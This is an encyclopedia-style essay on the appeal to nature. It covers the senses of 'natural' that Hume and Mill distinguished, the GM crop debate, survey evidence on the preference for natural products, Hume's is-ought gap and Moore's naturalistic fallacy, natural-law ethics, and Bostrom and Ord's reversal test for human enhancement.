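# Appeal to nature: why "natural" is not the same as good

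## The argument and the meanings of "natural"

An appeal to nature is an argument that something is good, right or safe because it is natural, or bad, wrong or dangerous because it is unnatural. People argue this way about food, medicine, farming, sex and new technology, and advertisers use the argument to sell almost anything that goes in or on the body. Popular guides to critical thinking usually list it as a fallacy. They sometimes call it the "naturalistic fallacy", but that is properly the philosopher G. E. Moore's name for a different idea. Philosophers have criticized the argument since at least the eighteenth century. They still disagree about exactly what is wrong with it, and a few versions of it are reasonable.

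Written out in full, the argument runs in two directions:

- N is natural. Everything natural is good. Therefore, N is good.
- U is unnatural. Everything unnatural is bad. Therefore, U is bad.

The middle sentence in each is the bridge premise, which links being natural to being good. "Healthy", "safe" or "morally acceptable" can replace "good" without changing the structure.

People rarely state the bridge premise. The philosopher Andrei Moldovan quotes one clear example in *On Appeals to Nature and their Use in the Public Controversy* (2018). Defending sunbathing in a 2013 interview, Gwyneth Paltrow said, "I don't think anything that is natural can be bad for you." More often, the speaker only calls something unnatural, as in a song that argues against homosexuality simply by saying it's "not natural".

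The argument "unnatural, therefore bad" lacks a premise connecting the two. If a critic supplies that premise, the argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, but the critic has credited the speaker with a generalization that many people would reject immediately. If the critic leaves it out, the speaker doesn't have to defend natural poisons such as hemlock, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Moldovan prefers to leave the premise out, on grounds of charity.

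### Genetically modified crops

Moldovan's detailed example is the public dispute over genetically modified food, which went on sale in 1994. In the Eurobarometer surveys, the share of EU citizens who wanted to encourage genetic-engineering research on plants fell from 74% in 1991 to 27% in 2005. In interviews that Cooley, Goreham and Youngs conducted in 2004, one respondent called the new gene combinations "contamination" because they had not existed in the natural environment before. Cooley and Goreham reconstructed the reasoning as an argument that modified crops are morally bad because they are unnatural and any unnatural object is morally bad. The corresponding argument for conventional crops is that they are natural and therefore good. The industry has used the same inference, as in a Monsanto advertisement that promised products "based on nature's own methods".

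Both arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise. Which premise is false depends on what "natural" means. David Hume, in *Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, complained that no word is "more ambiguous and equivocal". He distinguished three meanings of "natural", as the opposite of miraculous, of unusual, and of artificial.

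In one sense, "natural" covers whatever obeys the laws of nature, and only miracles are unnatural. A corn plant with an inserted gene obeys the same chemistry as a dandelion, so the claim that modified crops are unnatural is false. Conventional crops are natural by this definition, but the bridge premise that natural things are good fails because smallpox is natural too. Hume observed that vice and virtue are equally natural in this sense.

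If "natural" instead covers whatever happens without human agency, modified crops count as unnatural, but so does nearly everything else on a farm, since farmers produced the conventional varieties through generations of selection and crossbreeding. The philosopher Helena Siipi, whose work Moldovan discusses, suggests treating naturalness as a matter of degree, which would make modified crops more unnatural than conventional ones. Even that is not straightforward, because some modified crops need no pesticides and so involve less intervention in the field. This definition also makes the bridge premise less plausible, because hurricanes happen without human agency and nobody calls them good. Hume similarly argues that virtuous and vicious actions are both artificial, because people perform them with some design in mind.

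Cooley and Goreham grant that modified crops are unnatural if "natural" means usual, since they are rare among all the organisms that have ever lived. But acts of great generosity are also rare, and pain is common. Hume wrote that heroic virtue is "as little natural as the most brutal barbarity". He added that there is no exact boundary between frequent and rare, because it depends on the examples a person has observed. According to *What Is “Natural”?*, a survey of US consumers, 92% of the country's corn is genetically modified, so someone who judged by American cornfields would call unmodified corn rare.

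"Natural" can also mean suitable, as when the World Health Organization calls breast milk the natural first food for babies. With this meaning, the bridge premise is quite sensible, because people have a reason to reject a food that is unfit to eat. But the factual premise, that modified crops are unsuitable, now needs evidence. Moldovan cites a 2013 review in which Nicolia and colleagues catalogued 1,783 studies of the health and environmental effects of modified crops and found no significant hazards directly connected with them. A crop can also be unsuitable for the place where farmers plant it, as an invasive species is. That might be true of some modified crops, and somebody would have to check each one.

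None of these meanings makes both premises true. The argument seems convincing when a listener takes "unnatural" to mean "made in a laboratory" in one premise and "unfit to eat" in the other.

### Mill's dilemma

John Stuart Mill, in *Nature*, used the ambiguity to pose a dilemma for anyone who tells people to follow nature. According to Mill, the word has two main meanings. It can mean everything that exists and happens, together with its causes, or only what happens without voluntary human action.

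If nature is everything that happens, the advice to "follow nature" is empty, because nobody can do anything else. A person who eats food and a person who swallows poison both follow the laws of nature equally. Mill argued that studying those laws is still useful. Someone crossing a narrow bridge with no parapet does well to pay attention to the laws of equilibrium, even though falling would also follow the laws of nature. "Study nature" is therefore excellent advice, and Mill suspected that many people who say "follow nature" confusedly mean this. But it is advice about means, and is as useful to a poisoner as to a doctor.

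If "nature" means what happens without human intervention, people can choose whether to follow it, but Mill called the advice to do so irrational and immoral. He thought it irrational because the whole point of acting is to alter the spontaneous course of things. Digging, ploughing, building and wearing clothes all break the rule, and anyone who admires a bridge or a lightning rod admits that nature can be improved on. He thought it immoral because a person who imitated natural events would be the wickedest alive. Every day, those events do to people "nearly all the things which men are hanged or imprisoned for doing". They burn, starve, freeze and poison, and they kill every living being, often after long torment. A swarm of locusts ruins good and bad people alike.

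Mill expected the reply that these horrors serve good ends. He answered that even if they do, no one thinks we would promote good ends by copying them. He added that no one really believes the reply, since anyone who did would have to consider it impious to drain a marsh, cure a toothache or put up an umbrella.

A defender can propose following only some parts of nature, but then needs another standard to select them. One popular standard is purpose. On this view, an instinct exists for something, so frustrating it is wrong. Mill answered that if anything in the living world looks designed, it is the equipment animals use to torment and devour one another. The bridge premise therefore also fails when "natural" means serving a natural purpose.

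The dilemma does not refute one position, held by an organic farmer whom Moldovan quotes. The farmer thinks that farms tend to correct their own pest problems and that outside corrections often cause bigger ones. This is a prediction about what happens when people meddle with a complicated system. It may be right or wrong in each case, but Mill's examples of nature's horrors don't refute it.

### What kind of mistake it is

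If the bridge premise belongs in the argument, the appeal to nature is, strictly speaking, a valid argument with a false premise rather than a fallacy, like the argument that whales are fish because they swim and everything that swims is a fish. Most bioethicists in the debate over modified crops have treated it this way, taking the meanings of "natural" one at a time and looking for the false premise in each version.

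In Fallacy Files' *Appeal to Nature*, an entry in an online guide to bad arguments, Gary Curtis leaves out the bridge premise and attributes the fallacy to the word itself, because "natural" implies praise and "unnatural" implies condemnation. Someone who calls modified corn unnatural has already judged it. Unless separate evidence supports that judgment, the argument begs the question, meaning that it assumes what it was supposed to prove.

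Moldovan's first objection is that Curtis describes the evaluation as concealed, but competent speakers normally notice the evaluation a word carries. Anyone who knows the word "cur" recognizes its contempt and can separate that from the plain description, a mongrel dog, so it is unclear why "natural" would be different. If speakers kept missing the praise in "natural", the word should have lost it by now, since use determines meaning. The second objection is that many uses of the word carry no praise, as when an earthquake is called a natural disaster.

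Moldovan anticipates that Curtis could answer the point about earthquakes by saying that "natural" is loaded in only some of its senses. The complaint about concealment is also weaker than it seems, because an audience can recognize that a speaker is praising something and still accept the praise in place of a reason. A remark by Mill is harder to answer. He observes that people who say we ought to follow nature think they are giving information about what the right standard is, not just saying that we ought to do what we ought to do. So they must mean more by the word than an evaluation, and a critic still has to ask what else they mean.

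Moldovan's own answer is that "natural" sometimes has no definite meaning when a speaker uses it. His proposal relies on semantic externalism, the theory that the meaning of a speaker's words depends partly on the speaker's community. People talked about water for centuries without knowing its chemical composition, and they succeeded because they intended to use the word as others did. But relying on others' usage can fail. Someone who doesn't know that there were two writers named Alexandre Dumas might say that Dumas wrote *Camellias* and died in 1870. The son wrote the book and the father died in 1870, so the speaker has not managed to talk about either. Moldovan, adapting a test from the philosopher Herman Cappelen, thinks "natural" often fails in the same way. The community has several established uses, but the speaker hasn't noticed and means only "whatever people mean by it", so there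 is no determinate claim to assess. He suggests that Paltrow's remark may be an example.

Moldovan says a charitable listener can't just pick the meaning of "natural" that makes the argument strongest. Charity helps when a speaker meant something definite and we can't tell what, but it can't supply an intention the speaker never had.

The consumer survey partly fits this account. *What Is "Natural"?* found no ingredient that more than 70% of respondents considered natural, though over 60% considered corn and soybeans natural. But an ordinary vague word would produce the same disagreement and still have clear cases. Moldovan claims only that the diagnosis fits some speakers. The diagnosis does not fit an opponent of genetic engineering who carefully distinguishes gene combinations made by engineers from those that arise on their own. That person is making a definite claim, and the weak point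 in the argument is again the bridge premise.

### When it is a fair rule of thumb

Fallacy Files allows an exception. A diet of fruit, vegetables and whole grains is probably better than one of candy, pastries and sausages, and a shopper who knew nothing else about two foods could reasonably choose the more natural one. On this reading, the bridge premise becomes a weaker claim, "natural things of this sort are usually all right". A single counterexample doesn't refute this claim, because it creates only a presumption that contrary evidence can overturn.

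If such a rule is reliable, the most likely reason is a track record. When many people have eaten a food for generations, somebody would probably have noticed a fast-acting poison in it. A compound first made last year has no such record. Siipi similarly argues that familiarity, another meaning of "natural", is connected to whether food is healthy. But the evidence here is the long exposure. Naturalness is only a rough sign of that exposure, since a newly discovered berry has no record and pasteurized milk, which is artificial, has a long one.

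Long exposure to a substance is also weak evidence that it does no slow harm. People smoked tobacco for centuries before anyone established that it causes cancer. Curtis points out, in discussing an advertisement for additive-free cigarettes, that the carcinogens are natural components of the leaf.

Test results for a particular thing override the rule, whether they are good or bad. In 1994, a cautious shopper could fairly object that genetically modified food was new. After 1,783 studies, that objection is much weaker for crops already on the market, though a new crop would need its own tests. The rule also doesn't apply much beyond diet and lifestyle. In *Actually, natural is neutral*, Scott and Rozin argue that neither theory nor evidence supports the belief that natural things are generally better for human welfare.

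### How far the preference goes

Many people prefer natural things more strongly than a rule of thumb could justify. This is clearest when they prefer a natural item to a synthetic one that is the same in every practical respect. The psychologist Paul Rozin (2023), in *Americans believe in the benevolence of nature*, reported an online survey of 301 adults in five disaster-prone US states. Respondents compared a vitamin extracted from a plant with the same vitamin synthesized in a laboratory, and were told to assume that the two were chemically identical. When asked which was better, 57% chose the natural one, and most of the others called them equally good. Among those with any preference, 88% preferred the natural vitamin.

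If the two really are identical, naturalness can't be a sign of any difference between them. Still, 57% is probably an overestimate of how many people made a plain error. Rozin mentions a 2012 study by Li and Chapman which suggests that most Americans don't believe assurances that the two are identical. A respondent who suspects impurities in the laboratory version is reasoning normally from a premise that the experimenter asked everyone to drop. Others may have meant only that they like the idea of the plant.

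Answers to the other questions were mixed. Asked to compare a child choking on a cherry pit with a child choking on a rubber ball of the same size, with equally serious effects, 42% of respondents called the ball worse and hardly anyone chose the pit. Given two laundry soaps rated equally effective, 38% expected the natural one to clean better. But respondents showed no such preference between equally rated face masks, and only a quarter agreed that natural medicines usually work better than artificial ones. About half believed that humans create most of the deadliest poisons, although the deadliest known, botulinum toxin, is natural.

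Survey answers are cheap, so it matters whether people act on them. Dolan (2024), in *People overwhelmingly choose “natural” products, from chocolate to drugs*, described four experiments by Brian Meier of Gettysburg College and four co-authors:

| What participants chose between | Participants | Chose "natural" |
|---|---|---|
| Strength-enhancing drinks (both were water) | 174 students | 84% |
| Blood-clotting drugs given by finger prick (a sham) | 52 students | 73% of those who agreed to take part |
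| Chocolates that might upset the stomach | 98 students | 84% of those who volunteered |
| Stickers printed with different inks | 200 passersby | 66% |

These are real choices, but the labels, unlike the vitamin question, left participants free to guess that the natural drug was safer. That guess might be a fair use of a rule of thumb, though it's harder to say what the rule would be for stickers. The drug result also agrees with studies of hypothetical choices in larger samples. *The Influence of Safety, Efficacy, and Medical Condition Severity* (Meier and Lappas, 2016) reports five studies with 1,223 participants, and in the first two about 79% picked the natural drug.

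*The naturalness bias*, a review by Meier, Dillard and Lappas (2026), reports that some people say they would prefer a natural drug to a synthetic one even when the evidence in front of them shows that it is less safe or less effective. The review warns that patients may pass up a rigorously tested treatment for an herbal one. However, in two studies reported in *A Behavioral Confirmation and Reduction of the Natural versus Synthetic Drug Bias* (Meier, Dillard and colleagues, 2019), a rational appeal weakened the preference for natural drugs, and changes in how safe and effective people thought the drugs were accounted for the shift.

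## How it differs from Hume's is-ought gap and Moore's naturalistic fallacy

Critics of the appeal to nature often cite arguments that Hume published in 1740 and Moore published in 1903, though neither is mainly about naturalness. Hume asked how anyone gets from facts to duties, and Moore asked whether anyone can define "good". Hume's argument shows that an appeal to nature needs a bridge premise linking "natural" to "good". Moore's, if it works, rules out getting that premise by defining "good" as "natural", but neither argument shows that the premise is false.

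### Hume's gap

The passage comes at the end of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section of the *Treatise* just before the one on the meanings of "natural". Hume had noticed that writers on morality begin by proving that God exists or describing human affairs, then suddenly switch from "is" and "is not" to "ought" and "ought not" in every sentence. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wrote, these writers should explain it. They should also give a reason why it can be deduced from statements of an entirely different kind, which "seems altogether inconceivable".

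Hume had spent the section arguing that reason alone can't discover right and wrong. He suggested that if you look for the fact that makes a wilful murder vicious, you will find motives, passions and thoughts, but no vice until you notice your own disapproval. He also compared a child who kills a parent with a sapling that grows up and destroys the oak that seeded it. The trees stand in the same relation as the child and the parent, but nobody blames the sapling.

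The gap doesn't depend on this theory of moral feeling. Pigden, in *Naturalism*, treats it as an instance of a logical rule that the conclusion of a valid argument can't contain anything missing from the premises. Nor can anyone deduce a conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, and this doesn't make hedgehogs mysterious. The logician Arthur Prior found an apparent exception. From the premise that the English commonly drink tea, it follows that either the English commonly drink tea or "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". Pigden answers that the second half is irrelevant to the argument's validity, since it could be replaced with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" and the argument would still be valid. The rule can be proved if such irrelevant additions are excluded.

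The same rule covers "good". "Honey is natural, so honey is good" is invalid because "good" appears only in the conclusion. Adding the bridge premise that natural things are good makes the argument valid. Hume's point is then no longer an objection, though the speaker still has to defend the premise.

Every moral argument that starts from facts, even a good one, needs a premise of this kind. "This vaccine prevents a deadly disease, so we ought to use it" leaves that premise out. *Arguments from Nature* (de Sousa, 1980) uses vaccines to show how easily the gap can be filled, since hardly anyone denies that we should prevent disease when the side effects are small. A bad appeal to nature and a good argument for vaccination differ in how believable their missing premises are, so pointing out the gap isn't enough to tell them apart.

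The is-ought gap also doesn't show that natural things lack value. De Sousa warns against inferring "It's natural; therefore it's neither good nor bad". A thing may be good even if being natural doesn't guarantee it, and a critic who calls it neutral because it is natural draws a conclusion about value from a fact, just as the appeal to nature does.

### Moore's open question

A speaker might try to fill the gap by defining "good" as "natural", which would make the bridge premise true automatically. Moore argued against definitions of this kind.

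In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore held that goodness is a simple quality, like yellow. All yellow things may produce a certain kind of vibration in the light, but the vibration isn't what we mean by "yellow", and people saw the colour long before anyone knew about the vibration. Similarly, all good things may share some further property, such as being pleasant, and Moore thought ethics should try to find out what it is. In the first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that naming this further property defines "good".

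The name "naturalistic fallacy" is easy to confuse with the appeal to nature. But in the second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore explained that by "nature" he meant the subject matter of the natural sciences and psychology, roughly everything that exists in time. Pleasure is natural in this sense whether it comes from a sunset or a synthetic drug. He also applied the name to definitions of "good" in terms of a reality beyond the senses, and he said that he didn't care what anyone called the fallacy. Later writers used the name even more broadly. PhilPapers' *The naturalistic fallacy* lists deriving an "ought" from an "is", which was Hume's topic, as one of its meanings.

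Moore's case against such definitions is now known as the open-question argument. His main example was the proposal that "good" means "what we desire to desire". If that were right, then asking whether what we desire to desire is good would be like asking whether good things are good. In fact it's a question that a sensible person could wonder about. Sinclair (2019), in *The Naturalistic Fallacy and the History of Metaethics*, sets the argument out in premises, which in simplified form are:

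1. If "good" means some property N, then "Is N good?" is not an open question, because the meanings of the words settle it.
2. Whatever natural or metaphysical property anyone proposes as N, "Is N good?" is an open question.
3. Therefore, "good" doesn't mean any such property.
4. If it doesn't, then either it stands for something simple and indefinable or it means nothing.
5. "Good" means something.
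6. Therefore, "good" stands for something simple and indefinable.

Moore's argument also applies when N is naturalness. Someone who hears that hemlock is natural can ask whether it's good without misunderstanding either word. And if "good" meant "natural", the claim that natural things are good would mean only that natural things are natural.

Prior, in *The Naturalistic Fallacy* (1949), argued that the real force of Moore's argument is against people who want their principle to be both important and impossible to deny, because a definition that makes it undeniable also makes it trivial. Prior thought a bold enough person could escape by accepting the triviality. Someone who defines "good" as "pleasant" can deny that there is any goodness beyond pleasantness, and should then be willing to rename ethics "Hedonics". This position is consistent, but taking it would undermine an appeal to nature.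 For example, an advertiser who calls a shampoo "good" and means only that it is "natural" has given shoppers no reason to buy it.

### Objections to Moore's argument

In *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939), William Frankena charged that Moore's argument begs the question. As Sinclair explains it, an open question is one that the meanings of the words don't settle, so only someone who already rejects the proposed definition will accept the second premise. Moore could answer that "pleasure is good" looks nothing like "pleasure is pleasure", but correct definitions aren't always obvious. If they were, nobody could learn anything from analyzing a concept, a difficulty that philosophers call the paradox of analysis. "Good" might therefore have a definition that competent speakers haven't noticed.

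The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) gives a reply that goes back to W. D. Ross. When we accept a correct analysis, we normally come to see it as true by meaning, even if it surprised us at first. This doesn't happen with "pleasure is good", however long we think about it. Sinclair notes that some defenders now claim only a presumption against definitions of "good", because our sense that the question is open could be an illusion. Even this presumption puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that "good" means "natural".

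Another objection, influential since the 1970s, is that although "good" has no such definition, nothing follows about goodness itself. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning, since a child can understand "water" without knowing any chemistry, but chemists discovered by experiment that they name the same substance. Goodness and pleasantness might likewise be the same property even though the words differ in meaning. Moore overlooked this possibility because he took the meaning of a word to be the thing it names. Pigden concludes that neither Hume nor Moore refuted ethical naturalism, the view that moral facts are ultimately facts of some other kind.

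Moore's defenders reply that goodness is not like water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Derek Parfit argued that the concept of water leaves a gap for science to fill, because water is whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers. He argued that the concept of good has no such gap. Some philosophers still rely on the open-question argument, while others consider it refuted.

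This dispute does little to support the appeal to nature. Even if goodness is identical to some property that scientists can study, that property can't be naturalness in any everyday sense, because smallpox is natural and isn't good. Similarly, chemists would not have identified water with H2O if they had found lakes of water made of something else.

### How the mistakes come apart

A hedonist who defines "good" as "pleasant" commits Moore's fallacy but may not care whether a pleasure is natural or synthetic. Moore's example was Jeremy Bentham, who seemed to define "right" as "conducive to the general happiness" and then to use that definition to support the principle that general happiness is the right end of action. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore said that this undermines Bentham's reason for the principle, but that the principle might still be true. Henry Sidgwick also believed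 that only pleasure is good, but he avoided the fallacy because he didn't claim that "good" means "pleasant".

Someone might think a wild meadow is better than a lawn because it is natural, but admit that people who disagree aren't misusing the word "better". She is appealing to nature without committing Moore's fallacy. If she also states her premise that natural things are better, her argument has no is-ought gap, and its only fault is that the premise may be false.

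The argument "Everyone in this office answers email on Sundays, so you ought to as well" crosses Hume's is-ought gap without mentioning nature or defining anything. The missing premise is that you ought to do what your colleagues do.

### Moore on the normal and the necessary

Moore also criticized the praise of nature directly, and much of this criticism would hold even if the open-question argument failed. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, he considered the old advice to live according to nature, which he found in the Stoics and Rousseau. If everything natural were equally good, there would be no need for ethics, which distinguishes good from bad. The advice must therefore recommend only some part of nature, and Moore thought people usually meant either what is normal or what is necessary.

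Moore's example of the normal is health. The argument is that nature seems to determine what health is, and health is obviously good, so nature seems to determine what is good in this case. Moore replied that disease is also a product of nature. He concluded that, in purely scientific terms, health can only be the normal state of an organism, so the argument assumes that the normal is good. He objected that Socrates and Shakespeare were not normal, and that "the abnormal is often better than the normal".

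Moore granted that health is good but denied that this is obvious. The everyday word "healthy" already implies praise, while the medical term, as he understood it, means only "normal". He thought confusing the two meanings was dangerous, because some recent books had argued that genius is a disease and suggested that nobody should encourage it.

Moore thought that people who talk about unnatural vices, or recommend the simple life of animals, use "natural" to mean something like "necessary for life". Necessity may excuse an otherwise undesirable act, but it's no reason to praise the act, or to stop at the bare minimum when we could improve our lives by doing more. Whatever is necessary is also necessary for some end, and somebody still has to show that the end is good; Moore remarked that life might be worth living only because it lets us study metaphysics.

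Moore concluded in *Naturalistic Ethics* that arguing from "natural", in these common senses, to "good" is "certainly fallacious". He then turned to Herbert Spencer's attempt to base ethics on evolution.

Moore treats health too quickly, because we can also define it without praising it by saying that a healthy organ does what it is for. If an epidemic damaged everyone's lungs, damaged lungs would be normal but still diseased. De Sousa describes a definition of function, from Larry Wright, Charles Taylor and others, that needs no designer: a thing has a function if its tendency to produce some result explains why it exists. Hearts exist because they pumped blood in ancestors who went on to reproduce, so a biologist can call a heart defective even if most hearts are like it.

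### Nature as what lets a creature flourish

The strongest philosophical defence of appealing to nature relies on standards of this sort. In the tradition that descends from Aristotle, "natural" means suited to a kind of creature, so that it can flourish, rather than untouched or usual. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian behind much of natural-law ethics, held that people naturally incline toward staying alive, raising children, living in society and knowing the truth, and that reason directs us to pursue these goods. Philippa Foot's *Natural Goodness* (2001) offers a secular version, in which an oak with weak roots is defective because oaks need strong ones, whatever anyone feels about oaks. Foot argued that humans need justice and promise-keeping in a similar way, so a person who lacks them has a natural defect.

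In *Transcending Our Biology*, Kirkham (2013) defends this way of thinking in disputes over technology, where people have objected to practices from dyeing cloth to in vitro fertilization as unnatural. Aristotle claimed that the human function is to reason, because reason sets us apart from other animals. A familiar objection is that washing socks sets us apart too, and Bernard Williams observed that the same argument could support a morality of making fire or killing things for fun. Kirkham answers that a person could stop washing socks and still live a human life, whereas reason is distinctive of how humans do everything.

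Darwin's theory raises a harder problem. As de Sousa explains, Aristotle could examine good specimens of a species, discover its essence and apply it to every member. Biologists no longer believe in such fixed essences. They still speak of functions, but a function in their sense depends on what helped ancestors reproduce, which may not be what makes anyone's life go well.

Kirkham accepts that biological facts alone can't supply an ethics, since it's unclear how they would connect with ethical judgments. Following Martha Nussbaum and Julia Annas, Kirkham relies on an account of human nature that is ethical from the start. People already judge that some lives go well, and they work out which human characteristics matter most by adjusting those judgments and their general principles to fit each other. Kirkham admits that this may be circular but doubts that anyone could start from a value-free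 position.

On Kirkham's account, someone who calls a technology unnatural is making an ethical judgment that it fits badly with a good human life. This avoids Hume's gap because the premise already contains a value, but the judgment needs reasons of its own. Kirkham largely agrees, saying that such a claim should begin an ethical debate and can't settle it. Using "unnatural" this way is defensible, but the speaker is no longer inferring that a thing is bad from the fact that it is unnatural.

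Foot's oak is harder to classify, because "defective" seems to be both a botanical fact and an evaluation. But a tapeworm with weak hooks is also defective, and that gives nobody a reason to help it. Being a good specimen is different from being worth promoting, so an argument from one to the other needs a premise to connect them. Aquinas openly supplied one that already contains an "ought", his first principle that we should pursue good and avoid evil.

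For human beings, a suitable premise is easy to find. Most people would agree that we should help one another get what we need to live well, and smallpox is no counterexample. Given that premise, facts about human nature become evidence about how we should treat people. If solitary confinement damages prisoners' minds, for example, that is a reason against it.

The difficulty is getting from such a general premise to particular rules. Pigden, writing before Foot's book appeared, said that requirements based on human biology would have to be reasonably specific, rationally binding or at least highly persuasive, and morally credible, and that nobody had yet produced any. The Catholic Church's condemnation of contraception as unnatural, which de Sousa mentions, shows how hard this is. The prohibition is specific, but if it rests only on the reproductive function of sex, it needs the premise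 that we must never frustrate a biological function, which few people believe. If it rests on the claim that contraception makes marriages worse, somebody has to show that it does. A natural-law theorist may answer that contraception violates a basic good whatever its effects, but that is a moral premise that the biology of reproduction can't establish.

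## Naturalness in the human enhancement debate and the reversal test

An enhancement is an intervention that improves a human capacity beyond its normal healthy state, or adds a new one. A drug that restores a patient's failing memory is a treatment, but the same drug is an enhancement if a healthy student takes it before an exam. Many people who welcome the treatment distrust the enhancement, and some of them say it is unnatural.

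### Objections with and without nature

Leon Kass, in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls* (2003), called the pursuit of "perfection" the deepest source of public anxiety about biotechnology, and connected it with the fear of "man playing God". Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics, also objected to "unnatural" means. He argued that a student who improves by studying can understand how the effort produced the improvement, whereas someone who takes a pill plays no part in what it does. This is an objection to passivity, so it would apply equally to a wild mushroom with the same effect, but not to flashcards, which are artificial.

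The philosopher Michael Sandel argued in 2004 that it is good for people to be "open to the unbidden", and that genetic enhancement threatens this openness. The unbidden is close to nature in Mill's narrower sense, which is whatever happens without voluntary human action. But Sandel can't mean that people should welcome everything unbidden, since childhood leukemia is unbidden too. His argument needs a premise about good parenting that explains which traits parents should accept and why.

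Other objections are about the consequences of enhancement, and would be just as worrying if the enhancement were natural. People have predicted that greater intelligence would make us more easily bored, more competitive or better at inventing weapons. They have also predicted that the rich would buy it first and that the enhanced would oppress everyone else. The bioethicist Søren Holm doubted that intelligence would benefit anyone if everybody had more of it, and asked what the status of Eton and Oxford would be "if all could go there".

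In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspected that many of these predictions were due to a bias. Nobody can calculate the long-term effects of making a whole population more intelligent, so people have to rely on intuition, which may favour whatever already exists.

### Evidence for status quo bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as the error of judging an option better because it is the existing state of affairs. Their most striking evidence comes from a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price, including the one each customer already had.

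Most customers in both groups preferred the service they already had. Among those with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the reliable service.

Some of these customers may have had good reasons. A household used to power cuts might already own a generator. Bostrom and Ord accept that the results of any single study could be explained in other ways, but they report that further experiments ruled out many of these explanations, including the cost of switching and the effort of thinking about it. In another experiment, people deciding how to invest an imaginary inheritance were much more likely to choose an investment if the money was already in it, even though the instructions said that moving the money would cost almost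 nothing.

Preferring what one already has is not always a mistake. When experimenters randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered to swap, about 90% kept what they had. They may have become fond of it. Bostrom and Ord point out that such fondness can't justify an ethical judgment, which is about which outcome is better rather than which one the judge likes.

### The reversal test

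The test begins with a critic who thinks that raising some quantity would have bad consequences overall. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence, and they assume that raising it is medically safe and affordable. They ask the critic whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Almost everyone says no. A critic who says no believes that a change in either direction would make things worse, and therefore that our present intelligence is at a local optimum.

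It would be a remarkable coincidence if any small change in average intelligence, up or down, made things worse. Let G(x) be how good things are overall when average intelligence is x. If G slopes up or down at the present value, a small step in the uphill direction is an improvement. Small steps in both directions can make things worse only if the present value is a local peak, and most points on a typical curve are not peaks. So the critic needs a reason for thinking that the present value is one. A critic who can't supply a reason has not been proved wrong, but Bostrom and Ord think we should then suspect status quo bias.

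*Beyond Therapy*, a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, came close to applying the reversal test to its own argument. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, and asked whether, in that case, we should undo some of the past century's gains in life expectancy. It answered that it "would not favor rolling back the average lifespan", but it also denied that the present average was ideal, and did not pursue the question. Bostrom and Ord reply that if the council thinks both longer and shorter maximum lifespans would be worse, it should explain why.

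The test is weaker when the proposed change is large, as Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote. Someone who opposes both halving and doubling the human lifespan is committed only to the view that the best lifespan is between about 40 and 160 years, which is easy to believe. The council was discussing substantially longer lives, so it could have said that a modest extension would be good and a huge one bad, but it would then have had to support the modest one.

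### Four ways to answer it

Bostrom and Ord consider four kinds of reason a critic could give, and argue that none of them succeeds against enhancing intelligence.

**Evolutionary adaptation.** If a bigger or smaller heart had suited our ancestors better, natural selection would probably have produced it, so the ratio of heart size to body size is plausibly optimal. This argument works only if the trait does the same job now as it did then, its drawbacks haven't changed, evolution had enough time to reach the optimum, and what helped our ancestors reproduce also makes our lives go well. Bostrom and Ord think that hearts may meet these conditions but that intelligence does not, partly because our ancestors didn't have to read.

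**Transition costs.** The United States might be better off with the metric system but still be right not to switch, because switching is expensive. Making children smarter might also require new school curricula. Bostrom and Ord answer that a society would bear these costs once and keep the benefits permanently, and that schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons.

One objection to enhancing intelligence is that the unknown losses might be larger than the unknown gains. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty alone favours neither side, and that a more intelligent population might be better at preventing disasters such as pandemics. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, our small-brained ancestors, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern humans. The tribe could not have foreseen gains such as literature, music or science.

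In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) is less impressed by what the tribe would gain. He agrees that its members would probably live longer, but sees no good reason to think they would be happier, since people in pre-industrial societies seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial ones. This is a good objection if happiness is all that matters, but Bostrom and Ord also count art, humour and understanding as benefits in themselves. Someone who agrees with them can accept Clarke's evidence and still think the tribe should say yes. The example is also chosen with hindsight, from a lineage that survived its own inventions, so it is weak evidence about the odds for the next increase.

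On some views, called person-affecting, an act is good only if it benefits people who exist already or will exist whatever we do, so there is no general reason to create smarter people in place of others. But existing people could still benefit from having capable doctors and carers in their old age. They could also be enhanced themselves, and anyone who thinks it is foolish to eat lead paint because it lowers intelligence already believes that losing intelligence is bad for a person. Bostrom and Ord concede that a very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, but observe that we don't think growing up is bad for children.

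### The poisoned water supply

A critic may still think that transition costs or risks are reason enough to reject an enhancement. Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test so that nobody has to estimate these costs and risks separately.

Suppose that a chemical gets into the water supply and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage, lowering everyone's intelligence. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount, so taking it would keep the population at its current level. Most people would say that the population should take the therapy.

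Years later, the chemical starts to disappear. The therapy is permanent, so if people do nothing, their intelligence will rise to L + *d*. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to pour more poison into the reservoir to stay at L. People would have reached the same level, L + *d*, if they had taken the therapy when the water was clean. If it's good to let intelligence rise to that level after the poisoning, it seems good to raise it to that level without the poisoning.

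The story separates two meanings of "the status quo", the present level of intelligence and whatever happens if nobody intervenes. Ordinarily, doing nothing preserves the present level. Once the poison begins to disappear, doing nothing changes that level, and few people want to intervene to preserve it.

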